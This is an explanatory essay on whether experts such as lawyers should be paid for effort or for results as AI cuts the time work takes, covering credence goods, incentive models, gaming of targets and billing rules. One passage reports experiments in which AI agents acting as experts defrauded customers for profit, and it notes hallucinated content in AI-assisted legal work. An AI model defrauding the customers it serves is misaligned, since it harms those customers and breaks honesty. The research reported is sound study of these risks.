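# Paying experts for effort or for results when AI does the work

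## Paying experts for effort or for results

Lawyers commonly charge by the hour. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors by relative value units, which represent the resources a medical service takes. American colleges measure a student's progress in credit hours, which represent expected hours of class and study. These measures all track the effort that goes into expert work rather than the good it does. Buyers could accept that while more effort roughly meant more value. A language model can now draft a contract or write up a patient's visit in minutes, so the same piece of work may take a day of human effort or almost none.

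Economists have studied whether to pay experts for effort or for results since the 1970s. Their work explains why buyers of expert services settled for paying for effort, and why paying for results, which seems the obvious replacement, is prone to gaming, which means raising a measured figure without raising the value behind it.

### Why buyers pay for effort

A credence good is one whose buyer does not know what quality he needs and may not find out even after buying it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can judge by looking before they buy, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), where the typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether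 it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Similarly, if a lawyer spends a week on a contract and no dispute follows, the client cannot tell whether the week's work prevented one or an afternoon would have been enough.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit a customer's ignorance. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service to a customer who needs an expensive one, and overtreatment is the reverse. Overcharging is billing for an expensive service after providing a cheap one. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. It also cites a US Department of Transportation survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. Both figures are decades old, but they fit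 the suspicion that experts sell more to customers who know less.

The type of abuse depends on what the customer can check. If a garage's customer pays only when the car runs, the garage has to fix the fault, but it can overcharge by doing a minor repair and billing for a major one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do, but it can overtreat by replacing sound parts whenever that earns more. Trade chambers in many repair industries publish standard work-times so that customers who know nothing about repairs can at least compare the hours on the bill with the usual number.

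Erlei and Meub (2026) give a numerical example of this market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. A customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and a solution is worth 10 to him. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If customers can't check anything, self-interested experts always give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Competition pushes that price down to 3, big problems go unsolved, and the average customer gains 2. If customers can see which treatment they got, competition pushes the prices to 3 and 7. The expert then earns 1 either way, so he has no reason to lie, and the average customer gains 5. Requiring the expert to solve the problem also leaves the average customer with a gain of 5.

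In theory, customers do equally well whether they can verify the treatment or the expert guarantees the result. But in laboratory markets with human experts and customers, Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that liability for the result raised efficiency and that letting customers verify the treatment did not. This favours paying for results, at least where someone can easily establish whether the problem is gone. That is often difficult in legal advice, teaching and much of medicine.

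### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

"Results" can mean either outputs or outcomes. In a contract review, an input measure counts what goes into the work, such as the lawyer's hours or the tokens (small chunks of text) that a language model processes. An output measure counts what the lawyer delivers, here a reviewed contract with the risky clauses marked. An outcome measure records what changed for the client, such as a lower price from the supplier or fewer disputes.

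The client cares most about the outcome, which the lawyer controls least. The lawyer decides how many hours to work, but whether a dispute breaks out also depends on the supplier, the market and luck, and it may take five years to find out. Outputs fall between hours and outcomes. Anyone can count the contracts reviewed, but the count doesn't measure how good the reviews were.

Recorded hours have also been used to show care and to supervise work. When a contract turns out to have a gap, a court hearing a negligence claim may ask whether the lawyer took reasonable care, and a record of eight hours' reading is some evidence of it. A partner who sees forty minutes logged against a two-hundred-page agreement knows to check that file. Hours serve none of these purposes very well, including setting fees, since they can be idle or invented. But a firm that moves its fees from hours to results has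 replaced hours only for setting pay, and not for showing care or supervising work.

### What AI does to hours

This example uses three contracts and a lawyer's rate of $400 an hour. The figures are invented, and the last two columns assume that the firm uses AI only on the merger agreement.

| Contract | Worth to the client | Hours by hand | Bill | Hours, AI on the merger only | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
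| Confidentiality agreement | $1,000 | 2 | $800 | 2 | $800 |
| Supply contract | $3,000 | 5 | $2,000 | 5 | $2,000 |
| Merger agreement | $6,000 | 10 | $4,000 | 1 | $400 |

When people do all the work by hand, the more valuable contracts take more hours. Once the merger agreement takes only one hour, the most valuable job has the smallest bill, and the firm loses $3,600 unless it fills the nine hours it saved with other paying work.

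This happens because AI speeds up work unevenly. It helps with some tasks more than others, some lawyers use it more than others, and the tools change within months. If AI instead made every task ten times faster, the order would stay the same and the firm could simply charge $4,000 an hour. But when the same review can take ten hours or one, a client billed for ten hours cannot tell whether the contract was hard or the lawyer didn't use AI.

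Hours also do the other two jobs less well. A lawyer who bills an hour on a merger agreement may have carefully checked a good machine draft or only skimmed it. Partners used to open any file with suspiciously few hours, but so many files now have few hours that a low total no longer helps them choose which to check.

Cheaper work can also mean that prices that used to keep experts honest no longer do. In Erlei and Meub's example, the prices of 3 and 7 worked because the expert earned the same margin on both treatments. Suppose software cuts the cost of the expensive treatment from 6 to 3 while its price stays at 7. The expert then earns 4 on the expensive treatment and 1 on the cheap one, so a self-interested expert will recommend the expensive one to everybody. Competition should eventually bring the price down, but if an insurer or regulator sets the fees and revises them slowly, the difference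 in margins may last for years.

Perhaps customers could instead ask a chatbot what the job needs, since their ignorance was the original reason for counting effort. But the evidence on half-informed customers is discouraging. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), a field experiment, found that customers who told the seller their own rough diagnosis paid more on average, while those who consulted online ratings did better.

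AI experts are not honest by default either. In Erlei's experiments, human customers were warier of AI experts than of human ones when no liability rule protected them, yet the AI experts earned more than human experts did, at the customers' expense. Markets did better than the all-human ones when human experts delegated their decisions to a model and customers could see which objective the experts had chosen for it. Experts who chose a generous objective then won the business. The advantage disappeared when customers could not see the objective. Erlei and Meub later ran simulated markets in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every part. Over sixteen rounds, the customers learned to buy when prices were low, but they ignored the experts' margins and never got the experts to behave honestly. Instructing the experts to care about the customer's payoff almost eliminated fraud in the one-shot markets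 and made it rare in the repeated ones. These are stylised games, and newer models may behave differently, but the results give little reason to expect that buyers can stop worrying about what they pay for just because an AI does the work.

### How strongly to pay for a measured result

Suppose, then, that a client wants to tie the fee to a result. How much of the fee should depend on it? Economists have a standard model for this, and Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on information economics, derives it in a few lines. The fee has a fixed part and a part that moves with the result:

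pay = a + b × measured result

The measured result equals the expert's effort plus random noise with variance σ². Effort e places a burden of c·e²/2 on the expert, so each extra unit is harder than the one before, and c sets how fast the difficulty rises. The client is indifferent to risk, but the expert dislikes it to a degree r and values an uncertain fee at its average minus r·b²·σ²/2.

The expert works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives e = b/c. Put that effort into the two parties' joint gain (the value of the work, minus the cost of effort, minus the cost of risk) and look for the b that makes the gain largest. The answer is

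b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

If the measure has no noise, the share b equals 1 and the expert keeps the whole value of each extra unit of work. The share falls as the measure gets noisier, the expert gets more averse to risk, or effort gets harder to increase.

Suppose r = 0.5 and c = 2. A fairly precise measure of a contract review, such as the share of known problem clauses that the lawyer caught, might have a variance of 0.25, which gives b = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A noisy measure, such as the client's losses from disputes over the next five years, might have a variance of 4, which gives b = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The lawyer's effort is 0.4 under the first measure and 0.1 under the second, compared with the 0.5 that the client would choose if he could set effort directly.

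If the client pays the 0.8 rate on the noisy measure, the lawyer works harder, raising effort to 0.4. That work is worth 0.4, but the effort costs 0.16 and the risk costs the lawyer 0.64. Together the client and lawyer lose 0.40, so they would have been better off not signing the contract.

AI can affect both c and σ² in this formula. A tool that makes extra effort easier lowers c. Cutting c from 2 to 0.5 in the noisy case raises the best b from 0.2 to 0.5, which is an argument for moving towards paying for results as AI spreads, but only if the measure stays as good as it was. When a lawyer, a model and the client's own staff all worked on the contract, the result may be a weaker measure of the lawyer's effort than it used to be, and a larger σ² lowers the best b.

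The straight-line fee is a simplification. Georgiadis notes that a cliff-edge contract, with high pay above some threshold and low pay below it, can do better in this model. That finding depends heavily on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve, and in practice an expert who has reached the threshold has no reason to keep working. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom gave a better defence of the straight-line fee by showing that it is the best contract when the expert works continuously and can watch the result build up.

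### When part of the work goes unmeasured

The model so far has one task and one measure, which is rarely true of expert work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how much a second task changes the analysis. Their opening case was the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever was on the test.

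In the clearest version, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his care and attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because people take some satisfaction in their jobs, and that he does not mind how he divides it between speed and care. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus.

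The same logic applies to the contract review. Suppose the lawyer willingly works ten hours for a fixed fee, dividing them between flagging clauses and working out which ones matter to this particular client. The client can count the flagged clauses but cannot measure the judgment. If the value of the review is the product of the hours spent on each task, and the client asks for an even split, the review is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Now the client adds a bonus for each flagged clause. The lawyer may work longer, say twelve hours, but he spends them all on flagging because only flagging earns the bonus. The review is then worth 12 × 0 = 0. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, and the result does not depend on the expert being averse to risk.

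Most jobs are less extreme. In the teacher example, the right bonus depends on the value of a little more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If an extra unit of test preparation is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of something equally valuable, the bonus before any discount for noise falls from 1 to 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the bonus should be zero. If the displaced work is worth more than the test preparation, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for doing well on the test.

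This depends on whether the tasks compete. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one, and the bonus should be larger than the one-task model suggests. For example, a lawyer who has gone through every clause probably gives better advice about the contract. So the case against paying for results is weaker in some professions than in others, and finding out which ones requires looking at the work.

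Businesses seem to act accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to studies of electronics firms, where the difficulty of measuring a salesperson's sales was the best predictor that the firm would use its own employees instead of independent agents, whose pay depends much more on what they sell. They also suggest two solutions that don't require changing the bonus. The buyer can restrict what the expert does with the rest of his time, or split the job so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steady wage. If AI takes over the easily measured parts of a profession, this split may happen by itself. The people left would be doing the work that is hardest to measure, and the theory implies that they should receive fixed pay.

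### Goodhart's law and the forms of gaming

Some experts respond to a measure by working on the figure itself instead of putting effort, even misdirected effort, into the job. The British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, gave the general warning in the 1970s, about monetary policy. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) states it as a regularity noticed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter and better-known version from a 1997 article: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

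Steele adds that these regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data was collected. The link between hours and value was real in that sense, but it depended on people doing the work by hand, so AI can break it without anyone cheating. Buyers now want to rely on other links, such as those between a closed case and a satisfied customer or between a test score and an education. In many of the places where buyers want to use them, these links have yet to come under the same pressure.

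The English health service has an unusually full record of the effects of that pressure. From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based largely on targets such as waiting times, and managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) documented how managers and staff responded in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. The responses included all but one of the common forms of gaming, and the garage is an example of the other.

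- Padding means recording more work than the job needed. Overcharging and overtreatment at the garage are both padding, and so is a bill for ten hours of drafting that a model did in one. It is the usual vice of input measures, though outputs can be padded too, for instance by splitting one case into two.
- Case selection means taking the easy clients. After the publication of surgeons' death rates there were reports, only anecdotal, of surgeons avoiding high-risk patients, who stood to gain most from an operation. With death rates around 2 per cent, one extra death transforms a surgeon's figures for the year. Bevan and Hood doubt that risk adjustment, which corrects results for how ill the patients were at the start, can solve that.
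- Relabelling changes the category and leaves the facts alone. Hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within twelve hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to under the eight-minute target.
- Shifting the baseline works on the figure that next year's target starts from. Soviet factory managers knew that planners would build on whatever they achieved, so a prudent one beat the plan by 5 per cent and never by 25. A consultant whose fee depends on savings has the mirror-image interest in a bad starting year.
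- Neglect of what is unmeasured is the two-task problem again. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

The official figures improved a great deal under the targets. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the star ratings.

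Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the figures came largely from the hospitals being graded and nobody had systematically audited them. Patient surveys give a partial check. In 2004/05, the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. That looks like a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the hospitals reported.

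## The law firm's billable hour

Hourly billing became standard in American law only in the 1970s. Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour* traces the change to companies that were building up their own legal departments. Their in-house lawyers wanted standard fees and clearer invoices from outside firms, whose bills had been hard to understand. Billing by the hour gave them a figure they could compare across firms.

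### How hours become fees, bonuses and profit

A lawyer at an hourly firm records his day in small units, often six minutes, and notes which client each one was for. The firm multiplies the total by his rate. Before the bill goes out, a partner, one of the firm's owners, strikes out any time she thinks the client won't pay for.

Firms use the same records to assess associates, the salaried lawyers who do much of the research and drafting. Large American firms commonly set associates a target of around 1,900 or 2,000 billable hours a year and pay a bonus to those who reach it. The partners share whatever remains after salaries and overheads, so they earn more when associates bill more.

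According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which draws on financial results from 184 US firms, lawyers at the hundred largest firms by revenue (the Am Law 100) had an average standard rate above $1,000 an hour in 2025, and lawyers at the other firms averaged around $600. Suppose an associate costs the firm $500,000 a year and bills 1,900 hours at $600, for a total of $1.14 million. Firms collect on average 85.6 per cent of the value of their associates' time, so the firm collects about $976,000 and the partners keep about $476,000. If AI removes a tenth of the associate's hours and no other work replaces them, the firm collects about $98,000 less but still spends $500,000 on him, so the partners' share falls by about a fifth.

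An associate who finishes a ten-hour job in three also has a problem, because he has to find seven more hours of work or risk missing his bonus. He may prefer not to use the AI tool, or to spend the time he saved on more checking than the job needs.

But firms already go unpaid for many of their hours, and they lose no income if AI removes those. Jia cites 2023 research in which the average partner wrote off more than 300 hours a year, worth nearly $190,000. Much of that time went to learning an unfamiliar area of law, researching for longer than planned or correcting associates' drafts. If AI mostly removes that kind of work, a firm can save a good deal of time before its income falls.

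### Ten hours that become three

If a court motion that used to take an associate ten hours at $600 an hour takes three with AI, including the time to check the draft, the bill at that rate falls from $6,000 to $1,800. The firm could keep its rate, raise it until the bill is back at $6,000, or quote a fixed fee that splits the $4,200 saving equally with the client.

| Pricing | Client pays | Firm earns per hour worked | Saved hours the firm must resell at $600 to break even |
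|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate of $600 | $1,800 | $600 | 7 |
| Rate of $2,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Fixed fee, saving split | $3,900 | $1,300 | 3.5 |

The last column shows why firms can disagree about whether AI threatens them. At the old rate, a firm that is short of work loses 70 per cent of its income from the motion, but a firm with clients waiting loses nothing because it can sell them the seven hours it saves. The fixed fee is better for the busy firm too. If it resells all seven hours, it earns $8,100 from the ten hours that used to bring in $6,000, and the client still pays 35 per cent less.

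At the $2,000 rate, the client pays the same as before for the same motion and gets it sooner. Thomson Reuters nevertheless doubts that clients would accept that hourly rate for an associate, even when one hour replaces ten. Clients can compare it with last year's rates, and they see no reason why the firm should keep the whole saving.

### What lawyers may charge for

The firm cannot simply keep billing ten hours. Rule 1.5 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which the states have adopted in various versions, bars lawyers from charging an unreasonable fee. The rule lists eight factors for judging what is reasonable. Time and labour come first, followed by others, including the skill the work required, the usual local price, the amount at stake and the result.

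The association's ethics committee applied the rule to hourly bills in Formal Opinion 93-379 (1993). A lawyer who has agreed to charge by the hour may bill only the hours he worked. If he flies to a hearing for one client and works on another client's case during the flight, he can't charge both for the same time. If he reuses research that an earlier client paid for, he can't bill the new client for the hours it originally took. The same reasoning limits the firm to billing three hours for the motion. The firm may still ask for a higher rate if the client agrees and the fee remains reasonable.

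Formal Opinion 512 (2024) extended this to generative AI. A lawyer who spends fifteen minutes giving a tool the facts of a case can bill for those fifteen minutes and for reviewing the draft. He generally can't bill for learning to use a tool that he will use regularly, because keeping up with his tools is part of being competent. If a client asks for a tool that the lawyer doesn't otherwise use, the two can agree in advance that the client will pay for the time spent learning it. The cost of software that works like a word processor is part of the firm's overhead, which the hourly rate already covers. When an outside supplier charges for each use, the firm may pass on the actual cost if it has told the client beforehand.

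The committee's treatment of fixed fees has been more controversial. It wrote that when a tool lets a lawyer finish much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, finds the limits on hourly bills understandable but the limits on the alternatives potentially troubling. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* similarly objects that the duty to bill actual hours comes from the client's agreement to pay by the hour, and that a client who agrees to a flat fee has made a different bargain. Virginia's state bar also departed from the committee. Under its Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, time is only one factor, and a fee can reflect the value of work that AI has made quicker.

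The critics have a good point. If a firm must pass on every hour it saves whichever way it charges, a fixed fee is in effect an hourly fee, and the firm has little financial reason to work faster. Admittedly, the committee wrote only that the old fee "may be" unreasonable, and a $3,900 fee that saves the client $2,100 would be easier to defend than an unchanged $6,000. But the committee gave no method for deciding how much of the saving a firm can keep. Oddly for a rule about reasonable fees, it also puts a firm that charged $6,000 for the same motion last year in a weaker position than a new firm with no earlier price to compare.

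### How much time AI saved in trials

A cut from ten hours to three is a larger saving than law students achieved in the main randomized trials. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these trials, in which students did realistic legal tasks with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

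Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The 127 students, from two law schools, completed six assignments using Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports, from the paper's working version, that Vincent AI cut the time by 14 to 37 per cent and o1-preview by 12 to 28 per cent in five of the six assignments. These savings would reduce the ten-hour motion to between 6.3 and 8.8 hours, and its bill to between $3,780 and $5,280 at the old rate.

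The work also got better in four of the six assignments, by 8 to 15 per cent with Vincent AI and by roughly 10 to 28 per cent with o1-preview. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and neither improved the one transactional task, drafting a confidentiality agreement. The graders found 11 hallucinations (material the model made up) in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent AI.

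In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. These figures are a poor guide to the effect on a client's bill. A 37 per cent cut in time raises output per hour by only 59 per cent, so the higher figures presumably reflect better work as well as faster work. A client billed by the hour doesn't pay extra for better work, so he gets a better document for less money and the firm earns less.

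A later trial showed that AI can also make good work worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports the results, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. Four Minnesota law professors gave about 100 students five sources on an unfamiliar area of law and up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out the rule. Students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote memos that were 50 to 70 per cent better, and finished sooner. All the students then applied the rule to a new case without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better.

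Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Clients who pay the highest rates presumably want strong memos, so they have the most to lose if a firm uses AI this way to save time.

Court staff earn salaries, so a court doesn't lose billings when they work faster. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment against a debtor who has not answered a lawsuit, and must check more than a dozen requirements in that time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. In 4 per cent, they found defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, and in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. They then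 built an AI assistant that points to the relevant passages in the case file and tested it with 66 law students. With the assistant, the students checked the average requirement 25.9 per cent faster and were 6.0 per cent more accurate. A court could use the saved time to clear more cases or to check each one properly, and the errors found in the audit are a strong reason to check each one properly.

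Law students may save more or less time than practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says* covers a five-month experiment in which the law firm Ashurst says AI halved its own lawyers' drafting time. That is a bigger saving than the students made, but drafting is only part of most legal jobs, and Ashurst was not neutral because it was testing its own investment. The models in all these trials are also well behind current ones, which can complete much longer tasks by themselves, so savings on drafting and research are probably larger now. Checking the draft may not have sped up as much, and a lawyer who skips it risks court sanctions.

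Saving time on each task doesn't necessarily mean working fewer hours either. Thomson Reuters' *AI makes lawyers work more, not less* uses a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to argue that the promised savings may not materialise. A firm that bills by the hour can charge for the extra work as long as its clients will pay.

### What firms and clients have done so far

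At the start of 2026, large firms' accounts showed little sign that AI was costing them money. Thomson Reuters found that in 2025 the average firm's billable hours rose by 1.9 per cent, its rates by 7.3 per cent and its profit by 13 per cent. Spending on technology rose by 9.7 per cent, and firms employed 2.9 per cent more lawyers than the year before. In Thomson Reuters' billing data on corporate legal departments, about 90 per cent of legal spending still went through standard hourly rates, but this data doesn't cover people who need a divorce or a will. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to law firms, so it has an interest in portraying hourly billing as out of date.

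Law firms probably raised their rates because tariffs, new regulation and political upheaval gave companies more legal problems in 2025, rather than to make up for hours lost to AI. Hours were rising along with rates. At 7.3 per cent a year, a $600 rate would take about 17 years to reach the $2,000 needed to keep the fee for the motion unchanged. Thomson Reuters also reports that firm leaders were not using AI to justify higher rates and worried more about proving that they were still worth the current ones. Clients coped with the cost partly by moving work to cheaper firms, so they paid less per hour on average even though the typical firm had raised its rates.

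Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) shows that in the first quarter of 2026 Am Law 100 firms raised their rates by 9.8 per cent over 2025's record level, and that billable hours across the market grew by 2.7 per cent, about three times the long-run average. By October, two new industry reports had found different effects of AI, which The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) compares. Clio's report found that AI was raising billable hours, while Everlaw's found that in-house lawyers were using AI to cut their use of outside firms. Both companies sell software to lawyers. The findings can both be true, since a firm can bill more hours on the work it still has while its clients stop sending it the simpler jobs.

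A client who prepares the motion himself pays the firm nothing, which is worse for the firm than any outcome in the table. This risk gives firms a reason to offer fixed prices before clients insist on them. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reported in June that firms were charging fixed or value-based fees for a growing share of British legal work.

Baker McKenzie, one of the ten largest firms in the Am Law 100, went further in November. Speck (2026), in *WSJ: Baker McKenzie Looks to Abandon the Billable Hour as Default*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the firm had begun charging clients for value as part of a move towards AI. Its chair, Sunny Mann, said that "the hourly rate isn't the right metric" and that he expected other firms to follow. He also expected AI to speed up deals, and suggested that clients may want more litigation if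 it gets cheaper. In the table's terms, he is betting that the firm can sell the hours it saves. The change is too recent to show whether clients will pay less, or how the firm decides what its work is worth.

New firms can avoid the problem because they have no hourly income to protect. Garfield AI, which the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised in 2025, uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It charges a set price for each letter or court document. These claims are about the easiest legal work to price in advance, since they are small and follow the same steps each time. Many businesses would otherwise have dropped them, because a lawyer's hourly bill could easily exceed the debt.

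### When a judge sets the fee

Sometimes a judge has to decide how many hours the work should have taken. Under some American laws, including civil rights statutes, the losing side pays the winner's lawyers. The judge usually multiplies a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate to get a figure known as the lodestar. In *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to leave out hours that were excessive, redundant or otherwise unnecessary.

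If a lawyer spent ten hours on the motion but most lawyers could now do it in three, a judge might decide that seven of the hours were unnecessary and award $1,800. An Ontario judge reasoned similarly in *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), four years before ChatGPT. While reducing the winning side's claim for legal costs, he remarked that AI research tools would have cut the lawyers' preparation time significantly.

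This would be hard to apply widely, because a judge would need to know how long the task takes a lawyer who uses the AI tools available at the time and checks the result properly. But if judges ignore AI, a lawyer who used it would collect $1,800 and one who didn't would collect $6,000 for the same motion. American judges have little room to reward the faster lawyer otherwise, because the Supreme Court allows awards above the lodestar only in rare cases.

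### Why clients keep paying by the hour

The best argument for hourly billing is that nobody knows at the start how much work a case will need. Suppose a lawsuit takes 50 hours if it settles early and 500 if it goes to trial, and that one in five goes to trial. The average is 140 hours, so a fixed fee based on $600 an hour would be $84,000. If the case settles, the client has paid $84,000 for $30,000 worth of work. If it goes to trial, the firm does $300,000 worth of work for the same fee. A firm with a hundred such cases would roughly break even, but a firm with two could be ruined. The clients most eager for a fixed fee may also be those who already know that the other side won't settle.

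AI weakens this argument somewhat. If it cut the hours by 70 per cent in both situations, the average fee would fall to $25,200 and the firm's loss on a trial would fall from $216,000 to $64,800, making fixed fees less risky for the firm. Trial hours would probably fall by less than that, because AI can't speed up witnesses or judges.

Clients also have trouble defending a fixed price to their own colleagues. In *Pricing AI-driven legal services*, MacEwen and Stanton describe a pattern they have seen as consultants to law firms. A company's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, asks for a fixed fee, often because the business has pressed for one. When the firm makes an offer, the general counsel realises that he will have to justify the figure to the business, and asks for a 15 per cent discount on the hourly rate instead. For the motion, he would be trading a fixed price of $3,900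 for a rate of $510 an hour, which comes to $1,530 if the firm takes three hours and $5,100 if it takes ten. This is consultants' experience rather than data, but it fits the economics of credence goods, since hours and rates are easier to compare with other bills than a fixed price is.

In-house lawyers told Thomson Reuters that they wanted firms to propose new ways of charging that took account of AI. Firms replied that a client's purchasing staff would divide any fixed price by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rates. By that calculation, the $3,900 fee works out at $1,300 an hour, more than double the old rate, although the client pays $2,100 less than before. Most clients didn't know whether or how their firms were using AI, and more than 80 per cent of senior in-house lawyers didn't require firms to use it.

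Some clients accept the fixed fee but still ask the firm to record its hours. MacEwen and Stanton say that these clients end up paying the lower of the fixed fee and the hourly total. If the motion takes three hours, the client pays the hourly total of $1,800. If it is hard and takes twelve, he pays the fixed $3,900 instead of $7,200. The firm bears the cost of every overrun and gains nothing by finishing early, so it would do better to refuse the fixed fee or quote a much higher one. The fee rewards faster work only if the client keeps paying $3,900 after he learns that the job took three hours.

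## Flat and contingent fees for lawyers

A law firm that stops billing by the hour can charge a flat fee for each case or a contingent fee, which is a share of what the client recovers. A flat fee pays for an output, because the lawyer earns it by finishing the case, whatever the result, while a contingent fee pays for an outcome. American lawyers used both long before legal AI, and economists have studied how each affects lawyers' work.

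Much of the evidence on flat fees comes from criminal defence. American governments must provide lawyers for defendants who can't afford them, and many pay private lawyers a set price per case. The evidence on contingent fees comes mainly from personal injury claims, because most states forbid such fees in criminal cases.

### Flat fees in criminal defence

From April 1993, every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia who couldn't afford a lawyer went to the Defender Association, a non-profit office whose lawyers earn salaries. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. The private lawyers received $1,333 for a case that ended before trial or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. A clerk assigned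 the cases by counting, so neither kind of lawyer could pick the easier ones.

Some defendants changed lawyers soon afterwards, which blurred the comparison. At their formal arraignment, 59 per cent of those assigned to the Defender Association still had its lawyers, but so did 15 per cent of the others, a difference of 44 percentage points. Of those assigned to the Association, 19.5 per cent received life sentences, compared with 26.2 per cent of the others. Dividing that gap by 0.44 suggests that having a salaried defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points. After adjusting for the defendants' records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated a reduction of 16 points, or 62 per cent. Salaried defenders also lowered the murder conviction rate by 19 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent, or about two and a half years.

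Salaried defenders' clients were found guilty of at least one charge about as often as appointed lawyers' clients. But they pleaded guilty much more often, probably to lesser charges, and so avoided the longest sentences. The flat fee gave appointed lawyers little reason to prepare for that kind of negotiation, since five full days of trial paid as much as all the preparation. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, defence lawyers spent a median of 436 hours preparing. At that rate, Philadelphia's $2,000 flat fee would have come to less than $5 an hour.

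A fee that low would probably cause problems even if it were not flat, and the two groups differed in other ways. The Defender Association's lawyers worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire experts, and some of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed said that judges preferred lawyers who kept cases moving. (Anderson had worked for the Defender Association.) Anderson and Heaton also cite a study of federal courts, where appointed lawyers earn an hourly wage. Public defenders there shortened sentences by 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in Philadelphia, so appointed lawyers can do worse than public defenders even without a flat fee.

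Comparing the same lawyer's work for different clients helps narrow down the causes. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2018) makes this comparison in Bexar County, Texas, where private lawyers take both court-assigned cases and clients who hire them directly. Defendants with an assigned lawyer were 50 per cent more likely to be convicted. Differences between the cases explained a third to a half of the gaps in results, and weaker lawyers signing up for court work explained at most another third. But the same lawyer, in the same year, tended to get worse results for assigned clients than for paying ones, and finished the assigned cases 13 per cent faster.

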